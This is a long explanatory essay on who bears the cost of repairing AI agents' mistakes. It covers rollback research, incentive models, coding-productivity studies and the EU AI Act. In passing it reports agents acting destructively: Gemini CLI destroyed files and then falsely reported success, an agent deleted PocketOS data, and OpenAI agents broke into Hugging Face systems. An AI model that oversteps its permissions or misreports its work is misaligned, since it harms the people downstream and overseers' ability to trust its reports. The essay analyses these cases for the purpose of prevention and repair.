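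Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval that has already been used. An employee could get a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, delete it, rewind the agent, and then use the same permission to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the simulated server checked only that the permission was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used permissions.

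Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks. Users and developers have reported related faults in all of them, and none guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. Google warns in its documentation that rewinding can't undo outside effects. One Cursor user complained that restoring a checkpoint also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

A rewind can also mislead the person who takes over. The restored conversation no longer contains the first payment, so if she asks the agent how much it sent Bob, it will probably answer $500. She needs an action log that the rewind can't alter.

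Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, not yet built, that would keep such a log for irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log, though they acknowledge that this model could make mistakes. If the agent asked to pay Bob the same amount again, the software would return the earlier result without paying. If the agent named a different recipient, the software would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab that similarly gives a restored agent saved responses so that it doesn't repeat finished actions.

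Checkpoints work much better when the whole environment can be restored along with the agent. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore both, and let the agent keep general lessons from the failed attempt while discarding claims about the environment's state. This raised average success on three benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points. A retailer can restore a test database this way, but not its customers' bank accounts.

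### When nobody knows whether an action happened

A payment can also go through while its confirmation gets lost. The agent then sees an error, and so does anyone who reads its log. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Without faults, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79 per cent of runs.

When a confirmation went missing and the software repeated the request, only 21 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded ended correctly. In 58 per cent of all runs, an action happened twice. Adding idempotency keys raised correct recovery only to 33 per cent, because just three of the 12 simulated services checked them. When Sah and colleagues made every service check them, recovery rose to 97 per cent and the duplicates disappeared. Here ordinary software created the keys from the details of the request,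 so the model could not invent a new one.

Much of the protection therefore has to come from whoever runs the receiving service. The retailer can attach the label "refund-30417" to the payment for claim 30417, but this prevents a second payment only if the payment company checks the label.

The timing of the fault matters as well. On four tasks where Sah and colleagues could interrupt a change halfway, these shares of otherwise successful runs recovered:

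| When the fault occurred | Repeat the request | Repeat it with a key | Check the system, then repeat if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

The software recovered from half-finished changes in only one task, a cloud task where it could detect which part already existed and continue from there. In another task, an interrupted command left behind a lock file, which blocks other programs, and every later attempt failed because of it. An engineer could delete that file in seconds if she knew about it and had access. Four simulated tasks are a small sample, and the software followed fixed retry rules, so a model that investigated freely might do better. Still, half-finished changes seem the most likely to be handed to a person, so a handoff record should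 list them first.

### What the research leaves out

*Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, compared with 269 that deal with how agents retrieve stored information. The 27 include works that correct the agent's own memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Reversing outside effects matters most to a customer, but according to the survey, the total almost certainly overstates how many works can do it.

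The survey also notes that prominent tests of agents check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. UndoBench, published a few months later, partly fills that gap, but it measures whether an agent and its software recover, as do the tests of STRATUS and of Yu and colleagues' method. A more useful test for the retailer would measure how long a support worker or an on-call engineer takes to fix an agent's mistake with only their normal access.

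### Delayed deletion and access to the undo

Delaying a deletion is simpler than reversing one. The system hides the data immediately but destroys it only after a set period, so recovery means cancelling the deletion. Railway's 48-hour delay and STRATUS's backup disk both work this way. The person who recovers the data doesn't need to know why the agent deleted it, and nobody has to write a compensating step for each kind of file.

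Like a saved copy, a delayed deletion helps only if the agent can't cut it short and it lasts until people notice the loss. Forty-eight hours would have been enough for PocketOS, whose founder knew within minutes, but not for a file an accountant opens once a month. The data also stays missing during the delay, so car rental staff would face the same queue on Saturday morning until somebody with access to the hosting account cancelled the deletion.

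That access is easy to overlook. The retailer's deploying team might build an undo into its agent console but give only its own members a login. The on-call engineer would then have to wake one of them at three in the morning. A support worker who needs to correct just one customer's claim would also be stuck if the only command reversed the whole run.

Undo is more useful in the systems these people already use, such as the support worker's claim screen. The support worker and the engineer should both be able to undo an action when the agent isn't running, since the engineer may have just stopped it. Undoing an action also shouldn't require permission to start the agent or give it new tasks.

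### Remediation has to come first

In *Remediation* (July 2025), the software engineer Jack Vanlightly argued that anyone who builds an agent should plan from the start how to repair its mistakes. In one of his examples, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then found the old folder empty and reported success.

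The user asked the agent to reverse the move, and it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that the error that leads an agent to do damage can also prevent it from repairing that damage. He therefore suggests recovery systems that don't depend on the agent, such as backups the agent can't alter and logs that record each operation before it is carried out. He also asks whether those logs contain enough information for a person to do the repair, a question developers can easily forget if they expect software to do it.

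paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, a blog post about releasing software, makes the same point about off switches. A team that tries to add one during an outage has to release new software, which is exactly what it is trying to avoid. The same goes for the code that corrects emails and payments, which somebody has to write before the mistake happens. At the retailer, that could be a tested program that emails a correction to any list of customers. Without one, the engineer would have to write it on the morning when 150 people hold a false refusal.

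### Does easy undo make people careless?

One objection is that people take more risks when they expect they can reverse the result. A returns manager who would have checked 20 of the agent's decisions before a run may skip the check if the screen shows "Undo available for 14 days". GoEX deliberately moves checking to after the agent acts, and STRATUS tries riskier repairs because it can undo them.

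There is little direct evidence either way. paddo cites data from Faros AI, an analytics company, in which the number of software changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. That rise could reflect carelessness, but the data don't link it to better undo. paddo also reports that the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases, about 18 per cent, while keeping reliability above 99.999 per cent. The reversals could reflect sloppy preparation or a very good safety net.

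Stripe's own software caught those releases and reversed them. The objection is much stronger when somebody else has to notice the mistake and reverse it. For the returns manager, undoing 150 refusals may look like one click, but support staff still have to talk to 150 customers. Removing the undo would only give them more work. It would be better to keep the checks the team would want if no undo existed, at least for payments and messages to customers. The team could also record each use of the undo, who had to do it, and how long the whole repair took. If support staff are reversing 50 decisions a week, the manager should know that before she approves the next run.

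## Why do teams that ship agents leave the clean-up to others?

Most of the preparation that would have helped the retailer's staff is ordinary engineering, such as saving the old flag values and holding the emails until morning. It takes the deploying team's time and money, while most of the benefit goes to support staff, operations engineers, customers and the payment company. Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality. Simple arithmetic shows when an externality leads a sensible team to skip work that would save money overall.

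### A model of the incentive

Let *C* be the yearly cost of taking care. Let *L*₀ be the clean-up loss to expect in a year without that care, and *L*₁ the loss to expect with it. Care is worthwhile for everyone together if

*C* < *L*₀ − *L*₁

The deploying team bears only a share *s* of the loss, so care is worthwhile for the team only if

*C* < *s* × (*L*₀ − *L*₁)

Suppose taking care would cost the returns team $40,000 a year and cut the expected loss from $150,000 to $30,000. Preventing that $120,000 of loss would leave everyone together $80,000 better off, but the team would break even only if it bore at least a third of the loss. The table shows an invented but plausible split of the loss.

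| Who bears the loss | Share | Without care | With care | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying team | 10% | $15,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Operations | 20% | $30,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Support | 40% | $60,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Customers and payment company | 30% | $45,000 | $9,000 | $36,000 |
| Total | 100% | $150,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

The team would have to spend $40,000 to save itself $12,000, so it doesn't spend the money. Even a considerate team will make the same choice if it never sees the other rows of the table.

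In principle the departments could make a deal. If support paid $30,000 towards the care, it would still save $18,000 overall, and the team would pay $10,000 to save $12,000. Such deals are probably rare, because support often first hears about an agent from a customer and has no budget for another team's engineering.

In the model, a team either takes care or doesn't, whereas a real team can take more or less care. The model is still a useful reminder that some clean-up isn't worth preventing. If removing the last $30,000 of loss would cost $50,000, the retailer should accept the loss. The model also deals with who pays for clean-up, which is separate from who does it. Support staff should keep handling angry customers because they are better at calming them than the engineers who configured the agent.

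### Why the team's share is small

Companies often judge a launch by how much people use the new tool. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Amazon had also made Kiro the recommended tool in a memo signed by two senior vice-presidents. A developer who has an agent write a change counts towards the usage target even if a colleague then spends a day undoing it. An Amazon engineer whom The Guardian calls Dina said her job had become mostly fixing what AI breaks, while management's message was that speed was "the number one priority". Amazon laid her off days after the interview. Hers is only one account from a very large company. A usage target can be a reasonable way to get people to try a new tool, but unless somebody also counts the repairs, it rewards teams for using the tool without considering the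 work it creates for others.

The harm also tends to arrive later than the benefit. The refund agent's 550 closed claims would be on a dashboard the next morning. A flag might cause the retailer's software to refuse a customer again six weeks later, when the people who launched the agent are working on something else. If half the loss arrives after a team has disbanded, the share of it that can influence the team's decisions falls by half.

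The rest of the cost is split across separate budgets, so no manager sees the total for what the agent did that night. The $24,000 in wrong refunds probably comes out of a general refunds account, and the support hours come out of the call centre's budget, where 150 extra conversations may look like a busy week.

Even a company that wanted to charge teams for clean-up would have to agree on what caused it. Suppose the retailer makes the deploying team pay 60 per cent of the clean-up its agent causes, but staff can trace only half of that clean-up to the agent. The team then pays only 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5), so spending $40,000 would save it $36,000. Tracing the cause takes judgement as well as evidence. Amazon, for instance, blamed the Kiro outage on the engineer's permissions and not on the tool. A later Amazon briefing note, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior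 engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), listed as one contributing factor new uses of AI whose safeguards "are not yet fully established". That may well be accurate, but it doesn't identify a team that should have established them.

Nobody seems to have measured *s* for a real team with a real agent. Researchers have measured whether AI moves work from one person to another, mostly in software development, and their results differ.

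### Experienced developers and their review load

The clearest sign that work shifts to other people comes from open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. A smaller group of experienced developers reviews each change, asks for corrections and decides whether to accept it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to such projects after GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a person types.

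The early version of Copilot officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C, from July 2020 to July 2022. If the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Copilot, any gap that opened between them after its release is an estimate of its effect.

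Projects in the supported languages added 17.7 per cent more lines of code and received 4.3 per cent more proposed changes. Contributors also made 2.4 per cent more revisions per proposed change before a project accepted or rejected it. In a separate analysis of 1,699 people, the least active quarter made 43.5 per cent more commits (saved changes), while the most active quarter made 19 per cent fewer and reviewed 6.5 per cent more of other people's proposed changes.

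This fits the model well, because the people who gained speed didn't have to check the result. But the extra burden was small. Experienced contributors had been doing about 166 reviews a year, so a 6.5 per cent increase added ten or eleven.

The evidence for that rise is also weaker than it first appears. In one of the two analyses, the rise passes only a lenient statistical test. Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language. They also chose the "most active" people by their activity before the release, and people picked for an unusually busy year tend to do less in the next one, whatever tools they have. A comparison with equally busy people working in other languages should remove most of this effect. Any effect that remains can't easily explain why reviewing went up, but it could account for some of the 19 per cent fall in commits.

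### Inheriting code from a stranger who used AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to a handover. In late 2024, volunteers added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Of the 75 who finished, 40 had inherited AI-assisted code and 35 had not. Most were experienced professionals.

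The people who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. Times varied so much that this gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.56). The data are consistent with anything from a 90-minute saving to a 38-minute delay. Borg and colleagues found no clear difference in code quality either. The first group finished about 31 per cent faster with AI, with no detectable burden on the next person in this experiment.

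The experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second stage to detect a medium one. Around half of the participants took breaks, and many of the recorded times are estimates that participants made later. Several of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells software for measuring code quality, or for the consultancy Equal Experts, though a finding of no difference doesn't obviously help either company.

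Only solutions that passed a set of acceptance tests went on to the second group. This made sense for a study of how easy code is to maintain, but it excluded the failures that cause the most clean-up. The refund agent's work resembles code handed on without testing.

### What the DORA surveys found

DORA (2025), a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 people who work in software. Among respondents in similar circumstances, those who relied more on AI reported that their teams delivered software faster. They also reported that more releases went wrong and needed a fix, and that more of their team's work was unplanned repair.

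In 2024, DORA associated a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption with a 1.5 per cent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 per cent rise in instability. In 2025, it associated AI adoption with faster delivery, but still with more instability.

DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm to products and staff where people used more AI. This counts against the argument a team might make that it can accept more failures if it fixes them faster. The finding matters for people downstream, because a quick repair by the developers doesn't recover the time support staff have already spent on the phone. But the survey doesn't show who did the repairs, and Google, which runs DORA, sells AI tools. The results are also correlations between people's own answers, which can be wrong. In one experiment DORA cites, AI slowed developers down by 19 per cent while they believed it had made them 20 per cent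 more efficient.

Most of these respondents weren't describing agents. In an interview, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), the journalist Jennifer Riggins recalls that 61 per cent of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an agent. A repeat would be useful, but DORA announced in September that it would not run the survey this year, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026).

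In its latest report, a guide to calculating the return on AI tools, DORA (2026) expects most organisations to become temporarily less productive when they adopt AI, partly because of a "verification tax", the time people spend checking what AI produced. The calculation also includes the instability reported in 2025 as a cost. InfoQ (2026) quotes DORA's warning to treat the results as a "high-uncertainty estimate meant to spark a conversation". A manager could use the same worksheet to estimate *L*₀, provided they collect hours from support and operations as well as developers.

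### Workslop and other vendors' figures

Outside software, the best-known measurements are of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab first surveyed 1,150 American office workers, 40 per cent of whom had received workslop in the past month (Fortune, 2025). Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, 18 per cent came from people who reported to the recipient and 16 per cent from managers. Later surveys brought the total to nearly 2,300 people in three countries, and BetterUp gives a similar rate of 44 per cent for Canada.

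Recipients said each case took them an hour and 56 minutes. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But a BetterUp researcher told AB magazine that this is only about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If they would have spent the rest of that time anyway, AI adds only about a sixth of the estimated cost, or roughly $1.5 million a year. That is still a lot of money, but it makes a much weaker case for buying the coaching that BetterUp sells.

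In the original survey 53 per cent admitted sending workslop, so many people must both send and receive it. They still have an incentive to send it, because it saves them time today, and the time they lose later comes from other people's shortcuts, which they can't prevent by being more careful themselves.

Other vendors report similar findings. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers. Its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes checking AI output as a new bottleneck. Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, found that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do. The same survey found that the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time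 Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Faros AI, the source of the earlier figure on changes merged without review, sells analytics to engineering managers. These companies may be right, and some have better data than any university, but each sells a remedy for the problem it reports.

### Why the findings disagree

Borg and colleagues measured how hard it is to work with one piece of accepted code, while Xu and colleagues counted how much reviewing people did, so both can be right. Suppose every change takes somebody downstream an hour to deal with, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 200, the downstream work doubles, but an experiment that compared individual changes would correctly find no difference between AI-written and human-written ones.

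The volume of code changes has risen quickly. Spotify's monthly total of accepted changes more than doubled as its developers took up AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Riggins, in her interview with Coelho, quotes a rise at Anthropic from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. People can't review twelve times as much code after four months just by working harder, so either software does most of the checking or much of the code is checked less.

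The studies also looked at different stages of the work and different people. Xu and colleagues counted revisions to code that reviewers hadn't yet accepted, the kind of code that the acceptance tests in *Echoes of AI* filtered out. They found the biggest increase in output among the least active contributors, whereas the participants in *Echoes of AI* were mostly professionals. The tools also improved a great deal between 2021 and 2025, so the older result may overstate how much correction today's code needs.

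None of this research covers an agent that pays refunds or edits customer records. The Alibaba experiment, in which chats with frustrated customers became much longer while chats overall became slightly shorter, came closest. A company can therefore benefit even while some of its staff are left with harder work, and a company-wide average won't show that extra difficulty.

### Making the deploying team carry the cost

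Software companies had a version of this problem long before agents. Developers wanted to release features, while operations staff had to keep the service running and fix it when a release broke it. Several of the solutions would suit agents, although the evidence for them is mostly companies' own accounts of using them.

Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, summed up the best-known one in 2006 as "you build it, you run it". The people who build a service are also on call for it. For the refund agent, this would move the operations row of the table to the deploying team and raise its share from 10 to 30 per cent. Care would then save the team $36,000, which is still $4,000 too little. Engineers' desire to avoid being woken at night might make up the difference. But nothing crashed that night, so the team would not have been paged. Shared on-call duty works for this kind of agent only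 if complaints from support can also page the team.

Operations staff can also refuse to take over a service until it is ready. Google's operations handbook describes a production readiness review, in which the engineers who will run a service examine its monitoring, its emergency procedures and how it could fail. For an agent, they could ask to see a successful restore of old values and a working off switch. This leaves *s* unchanged but makes care a condition of launching. If the refund agent would save the returns team $200,000 a year, the team will be willing to spend $40,000 to get it approved.

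Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction and demand too much, because they don't pay for the precautions. They could insist on $150,000 of precautions to prevent $120,000 of loss, and the team would still pay in order to launch. An agent's behaviour can also change without a new release. The retailer's agent went wrong after a change in the returns policy, so reviewers would have passed it the previous spring. The team would need a shorter review whenever the policy, the model or the agent's permissions changed. Support staff should be among the reviewers, since they do the largest share of the clean-up.

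At Google, operations engineers may hand a service back to its developers if it takes up too much of their time. The threat alone gives developers a reason to fix recurring faults. Support staff rarely have a similar power, because they can't send a caller to the engineers. At Commonwealth Bank, management reconsidered its forecast of calls only after a union and a workplace tribunal got involved. It would be simpler to give the head of support the right to switch off an agent after a set number of wrong decisions, and to leave it off until the deploying team had dealt with the cause.

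### Error budgets and internal bills

An error budget sets that kind of limit as a number. A team promises, for example, that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The team can release what it likes until it has used up those minutes, and then it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. In the model, the delay to its launches adds to the team's share of the loss, and a team with launch targets may care about that delay most.

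The usual budget would have missed the refund agent's mistakes because the agent was running all night. The retailer needs to count wrong decisions instead. If the agent handles 12,000 claims a month and the retailer tolerates an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the monthly budget is 60 wrong decisions. The 550 from that night would use up nine months' budget. Somebody has to check a sample of decisions to find the errors, because customers who receive money by mistake seldom complain. The team that deployed the agent shouldn't decide what counts as an error.

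The most direct remedy is to charge the deploying team for the clean-up. If it paid for the work of both operations and support, its share would rise to 70 per cent. Care would then save the team $84,000, more than twice what care costs. But the bill has to include more than wages. If each of the 150 wrongly refused customers takes 20 minutes of a support worker's time at $40 an hour, the charge for that night is only $2,000. The $24,000 in wrong refunds and any customers who never come back matter much more.

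Charging can also backfire. A team that pays for every complaint has a reason to make complaining difficult, for instance by hiding the phone number. Regularly sampling the agent's decisions would limit this, because the team would also pay for errors that nobody had reported. Support would have less reason to work efficiently if another team paid for every hour, but a fixed price for each corrected decision would address that. There seems to be no published test of internal charging for agents. An easier first step would be to record the hours and show them to whoever approves the next launch.

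A company can also make care cheaper for its teams. A refund team that bears 10 per cent of the loss won't spend $40,000 on care. But if the company built the saved copies, the email queue and the off switch once for every team, each might pay only $10,000. The refund team would then take care even with the same share of the loss, because it would spend $10,000 to save $12,000. Spotify did something similar as its changes multiplied, revising its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back releases across the engineering organisation. InfoQ's report on these revisions doesn't establish how much damage they prevented.

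### Amazon's rule on senior sign-off

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting. His briefing note, as reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Tech Brew (2026) reported that an Amazon spokesperson disputed the account of a new review process, and the company described the meeting as a normal part of its business. So it isn't clear how widely the rule applied or whether it was new.

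Treadwell was also one of the two executives who signed the memo recommending Kiro. Someone in his position is responsible both for getting engineers to use AI and for keeping the store running, so he bears a much larger share of the loss than any team below him. If the reports are right, it makes sense that the rule came from his level.

In the model, though, senior sign-off adds care but puts much of the work on the senior engineer instead of the person who used the AI. It makes compulsory the shift that Xu and colleagues observed. Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for eight colleagues who each produce five a day. At ten minutes a change, that takes six hours and 40 minutes. At two minutes a change, it takes 80 minutes, but the approval means very little. The senior engineer may also be blamed for any problems the review misses.

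The rule gives people a reason not to mention that they used AI, if saying so puts their change in a queue. It exempts senior engineers, who usually have the broadest permissions. It also applies to code changes, so it would not have stopped the refund agent, whose code may not have changed that week. Amazon hasn't published any results. A fair test would compare incidents and senior engineers' hours before and after the rule. A more promising version of the rule would reserve senior engineers' attention for changes that are hard to undo.

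### When another company inherits the work

All of these practices assume that the same managers oversee both the people who make the clean-up necessary and the people who do it.

| Practice | Why it doesn't reach another company |
|---|---|
| Shared on-call duty | The deploying team can't log in to the other company's systems to repair them |
| Readiness review | The other company has no seat at the review and may not know the agent exists |
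| Handing work back | Nobody at the deploying company has to accept it |
| Error budget | The deploying company doesn't count errors that only outsiders can see |
| Internal charging | No manager controls both budgets |
| Senior sign-off | The approver's employer doesn't pay for the outside damage |

Even a perfectly run company can take too little care when most of the loss falls on outsiders. In the refund case, 70 per cent of the loss falls inside the retailer, so an executive who added up the internal losses would approve the $40,000. If a different agent made bookings with thousands of small restaurants, and its mistakes put 80 per cent of the same loss on them, the company would save only $24,000 by spending that $40,000. Charging every department correctly wouldn't help, because the whole company would be in the position the returns team was in. Even if OpenAI had put its whole research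 staff on call in July, Hugging Face would still have had to rebuild its own machines.

Making care cheaper does help others to some extent. If it cost $10,000, the booking company would pay for it to save itself $24,000, and the restaurants would be $96,000 better off without asking for anything.

Companies that have a contract with the deploying company can bargain for better terms. The retailer's payment company could charge the retailer a fee for every refund it has to chase, much as payment firms already charge shops for disputed card payments. That fee would raise the retailer's share of the loss. The payment company could also refuse instructions from an agent that has no nightly limit. A small restaurant has little bargaining power against a large booking company, and a business that an agent reaches by accident has no contract to renegotiate. Such a business would have to rely on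 legal liability to make the deploying company bear that share of the loss.

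## What do fairness and law require of the deploying organisation?

A business that an agent harms by accident has no contract with the company that deployed the agent, so the business can recover its losses only if the law makes that company responsible. Four arguments support a duty to downstream people, but they differ in which people and losses they cover.

### Four grounds for a duty

The simplest argument is that whoever gains from a risky activity should pay for the damage it does. Gaining is a good reason to pay a larger share, but it can't be the whole basis of the duty. The retailer ran its refund agent overnight to save money, so it seems unfair to leave the payment company with the cost of chasing 400 refunds. But customers with valid claims also gain, because they normally get their money sooner, and so does the payment company, which earns fees from the retailer. Under this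 argument, a volunteer group whose free agent wiped a stranger's files would also owe nothing, because the group gained nothing.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi focused on prevention instead. He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions, whether or not anyone was at fault. The returns manager could have checked 20 of the agent's decisions in about an hour. To find the same mistake, the payment company would have had to ask for the returns policy and the details of each claim.

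This test doesn't always pick the deployer. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere, but its hosting company, Railway, could protect every customer at once by delaying deletions. Suppose the delay costs $50,000 to build and 10,000 customers would otherwise each spend $100 on their own backups. The delay would then cost $5 per customer instead of $100. A company that supplies many deployers will often have this kind of advantage. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That rules out most support workers, who don't know what the agent can do and can't change it.

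The third argument is that some preparation can only happen before the run. Nobody can save a flag's old value after the agent has overwritten it, and downstream people can't prepare for an agent they haven't heard of. So the deploying team has to arrange the records, the off switch and the named owner in advance. The team can rely on copies kept elsewhere, since Dropbox had kept William Baude's lecture notes without any special preparation for Claude. But somebody has to check beforehand that a copy exists, and only the people who know the agent is about to run can do that. I can find no good reply to this argument, though it doesn't settle who pays for the support staff's hours.

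The last argument is that the people affected never agreed to the risk. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), George Fletcher argued that two pilots flying in the same area impose no unfair risk on each other, because each endangers the other about equally. But a pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no similar danger to him, and Fletcher thought they should be able to recover their losses even if he was careful.

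Hugging Face, like the people in the houses, had not agreed to the risk when OpenAI's agents broke in. The retailer's payment company is in a weaker position because it signed a contract and set its prices. Support staff have agreed to even more, since the retailer pays them to deal with complaints, but they haven't agreed to do so without the facts.

The timing argument therefore seems the best basis for a duty to prepare, and it applies to everyone downstream. Lack of consent is the best basis for compensating strangers. Calabresi's test is more useful for dividing the cost of damage among companies that could each have prevented it.

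### Shared control, user mistakes and small teams

A deployer could fairly object that it doesn't control everything. It didn't train the model, and it may not know when the supplier changes it. At PocketOS, the customer, the programming tool, the model maker and the hosting company all had some influence over what happened.

Shared control over an agent is a reason for the deploying organisation and its suppliers to split the cost of harm, but it's a poor reason to make the injured person work out each one's share. A shopper who buys a faulty kettle can return it to the shop, and the shop can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The deploying organisation could likewise answer to downstream people first and recover what it can from its suppliers. This puts the risk of a bad supplier contract on the deployer, which might be far smaller than the model maker. So suppliers should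 have to give the deployer what only they can provide, such as notice of a new model version or logs they hold.

Suppliers may object that users misconfigure their tools, as Amazon did about the Kiro outage. Railway could say the same about the powerful token on Jer Crane's machine. The objection is stronger when the user ignored a clear warning or switched off a safeguard. When many users make the same mistake, the supplier can usually prevent it more easily than they can, by changing the default. The objection doesn't apply to the rental staff at the counter, because they hadn't misconfigured anything.

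The objection about small teams is harder to answer. If careful preparation costs $40,000 a year, a large retailer may easily afford it, but the expense could stop a five-person firm from using an agent. A rule that only big companies can afford to follow would also protect them from smaller competitors.

An organisation's duty can depend on what its agent can do. A bakery whose agent drafts replies for the owner to send needs almost no preparation, but a five-person software firm whose agent can delete the bookings of a hundred rental companies needs a lot, because the damage doesn't depend on the size of the firm. The firm can reduce the preparation it needs by removing the agent's permission to delete, which costs nothing. If the agent is useless without that permission and the firm can't afford a tested backup, it probably shouldn't deploy the agent yet.

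### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components in regulated products or systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether a person should get credit. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the classification depends on what a system is for and how an organisation uses it, so saying "It is just a chatbot" doesn't establish whether it is high-risk.

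The refund agent would almost certainly not be high-risk, but a lender's agent that turns down loans would be. Suppose the lender's agent wrongly refuses 150 people overnight.

The lender would need a log, because the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article doesn't require the system to save what a record held before changing it, so the lender could keep a fully compliant log of 150 overwritten credit files and still have no way to restore them.

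The people who oversee the agent must also be able to step in. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stop it in a safe state. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an undo, but reversing an output may not reverse its effects. If an overseer changes a refusal to an approval, the applicant may still have lost the house she wanted to buy. Only the people whom the lender assigns to oversight have this power, so a support worker can't use it if they are all in the deploying team.

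The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lender's own duties. The lender must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough in Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada. The lender must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

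The lender could sensibly use the Act by naming its senior support staff as overseers, which would give them a legal claim to training and real authority. But if it gave them the title without the power, they would be officially responsible for decisions they couldn't change. IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

### Incident reports and explanations

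The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The 150 wrong refusals might count if the agent had discriminated, but a plain misreading of the lending policy probably wouldn't.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider doesn't have all the facts in time, it may send an incomplete report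 first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause.

None of these reports goes to the people repairing the damage. A partner company could spend two weeks rebuilding its records while a regulator had the explanation. The deployer's contact with the provider could still help, because somebody has to collect the facts for it, and those facts would also be useful in a handoff record.

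The European Commission's *Article 86* gives an applicant who is refused the right to ask the lender for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge a wrong decision without knowing the reason for it.

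According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect. It covers only high-risk systems, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions made solely by software when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, it usually lets the person affected ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 86 adds most where a person made the final decision based on an AI's output.

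The right belongs to the customer, but it could also help the support worker who takes her call. A lender that must explain its refusals has to record the reasons, and it would be odd to have them ready for the customer but hide them from the worker she phones. However, the Act doesn't require the lender to share them with the worker.

### When these duties begin

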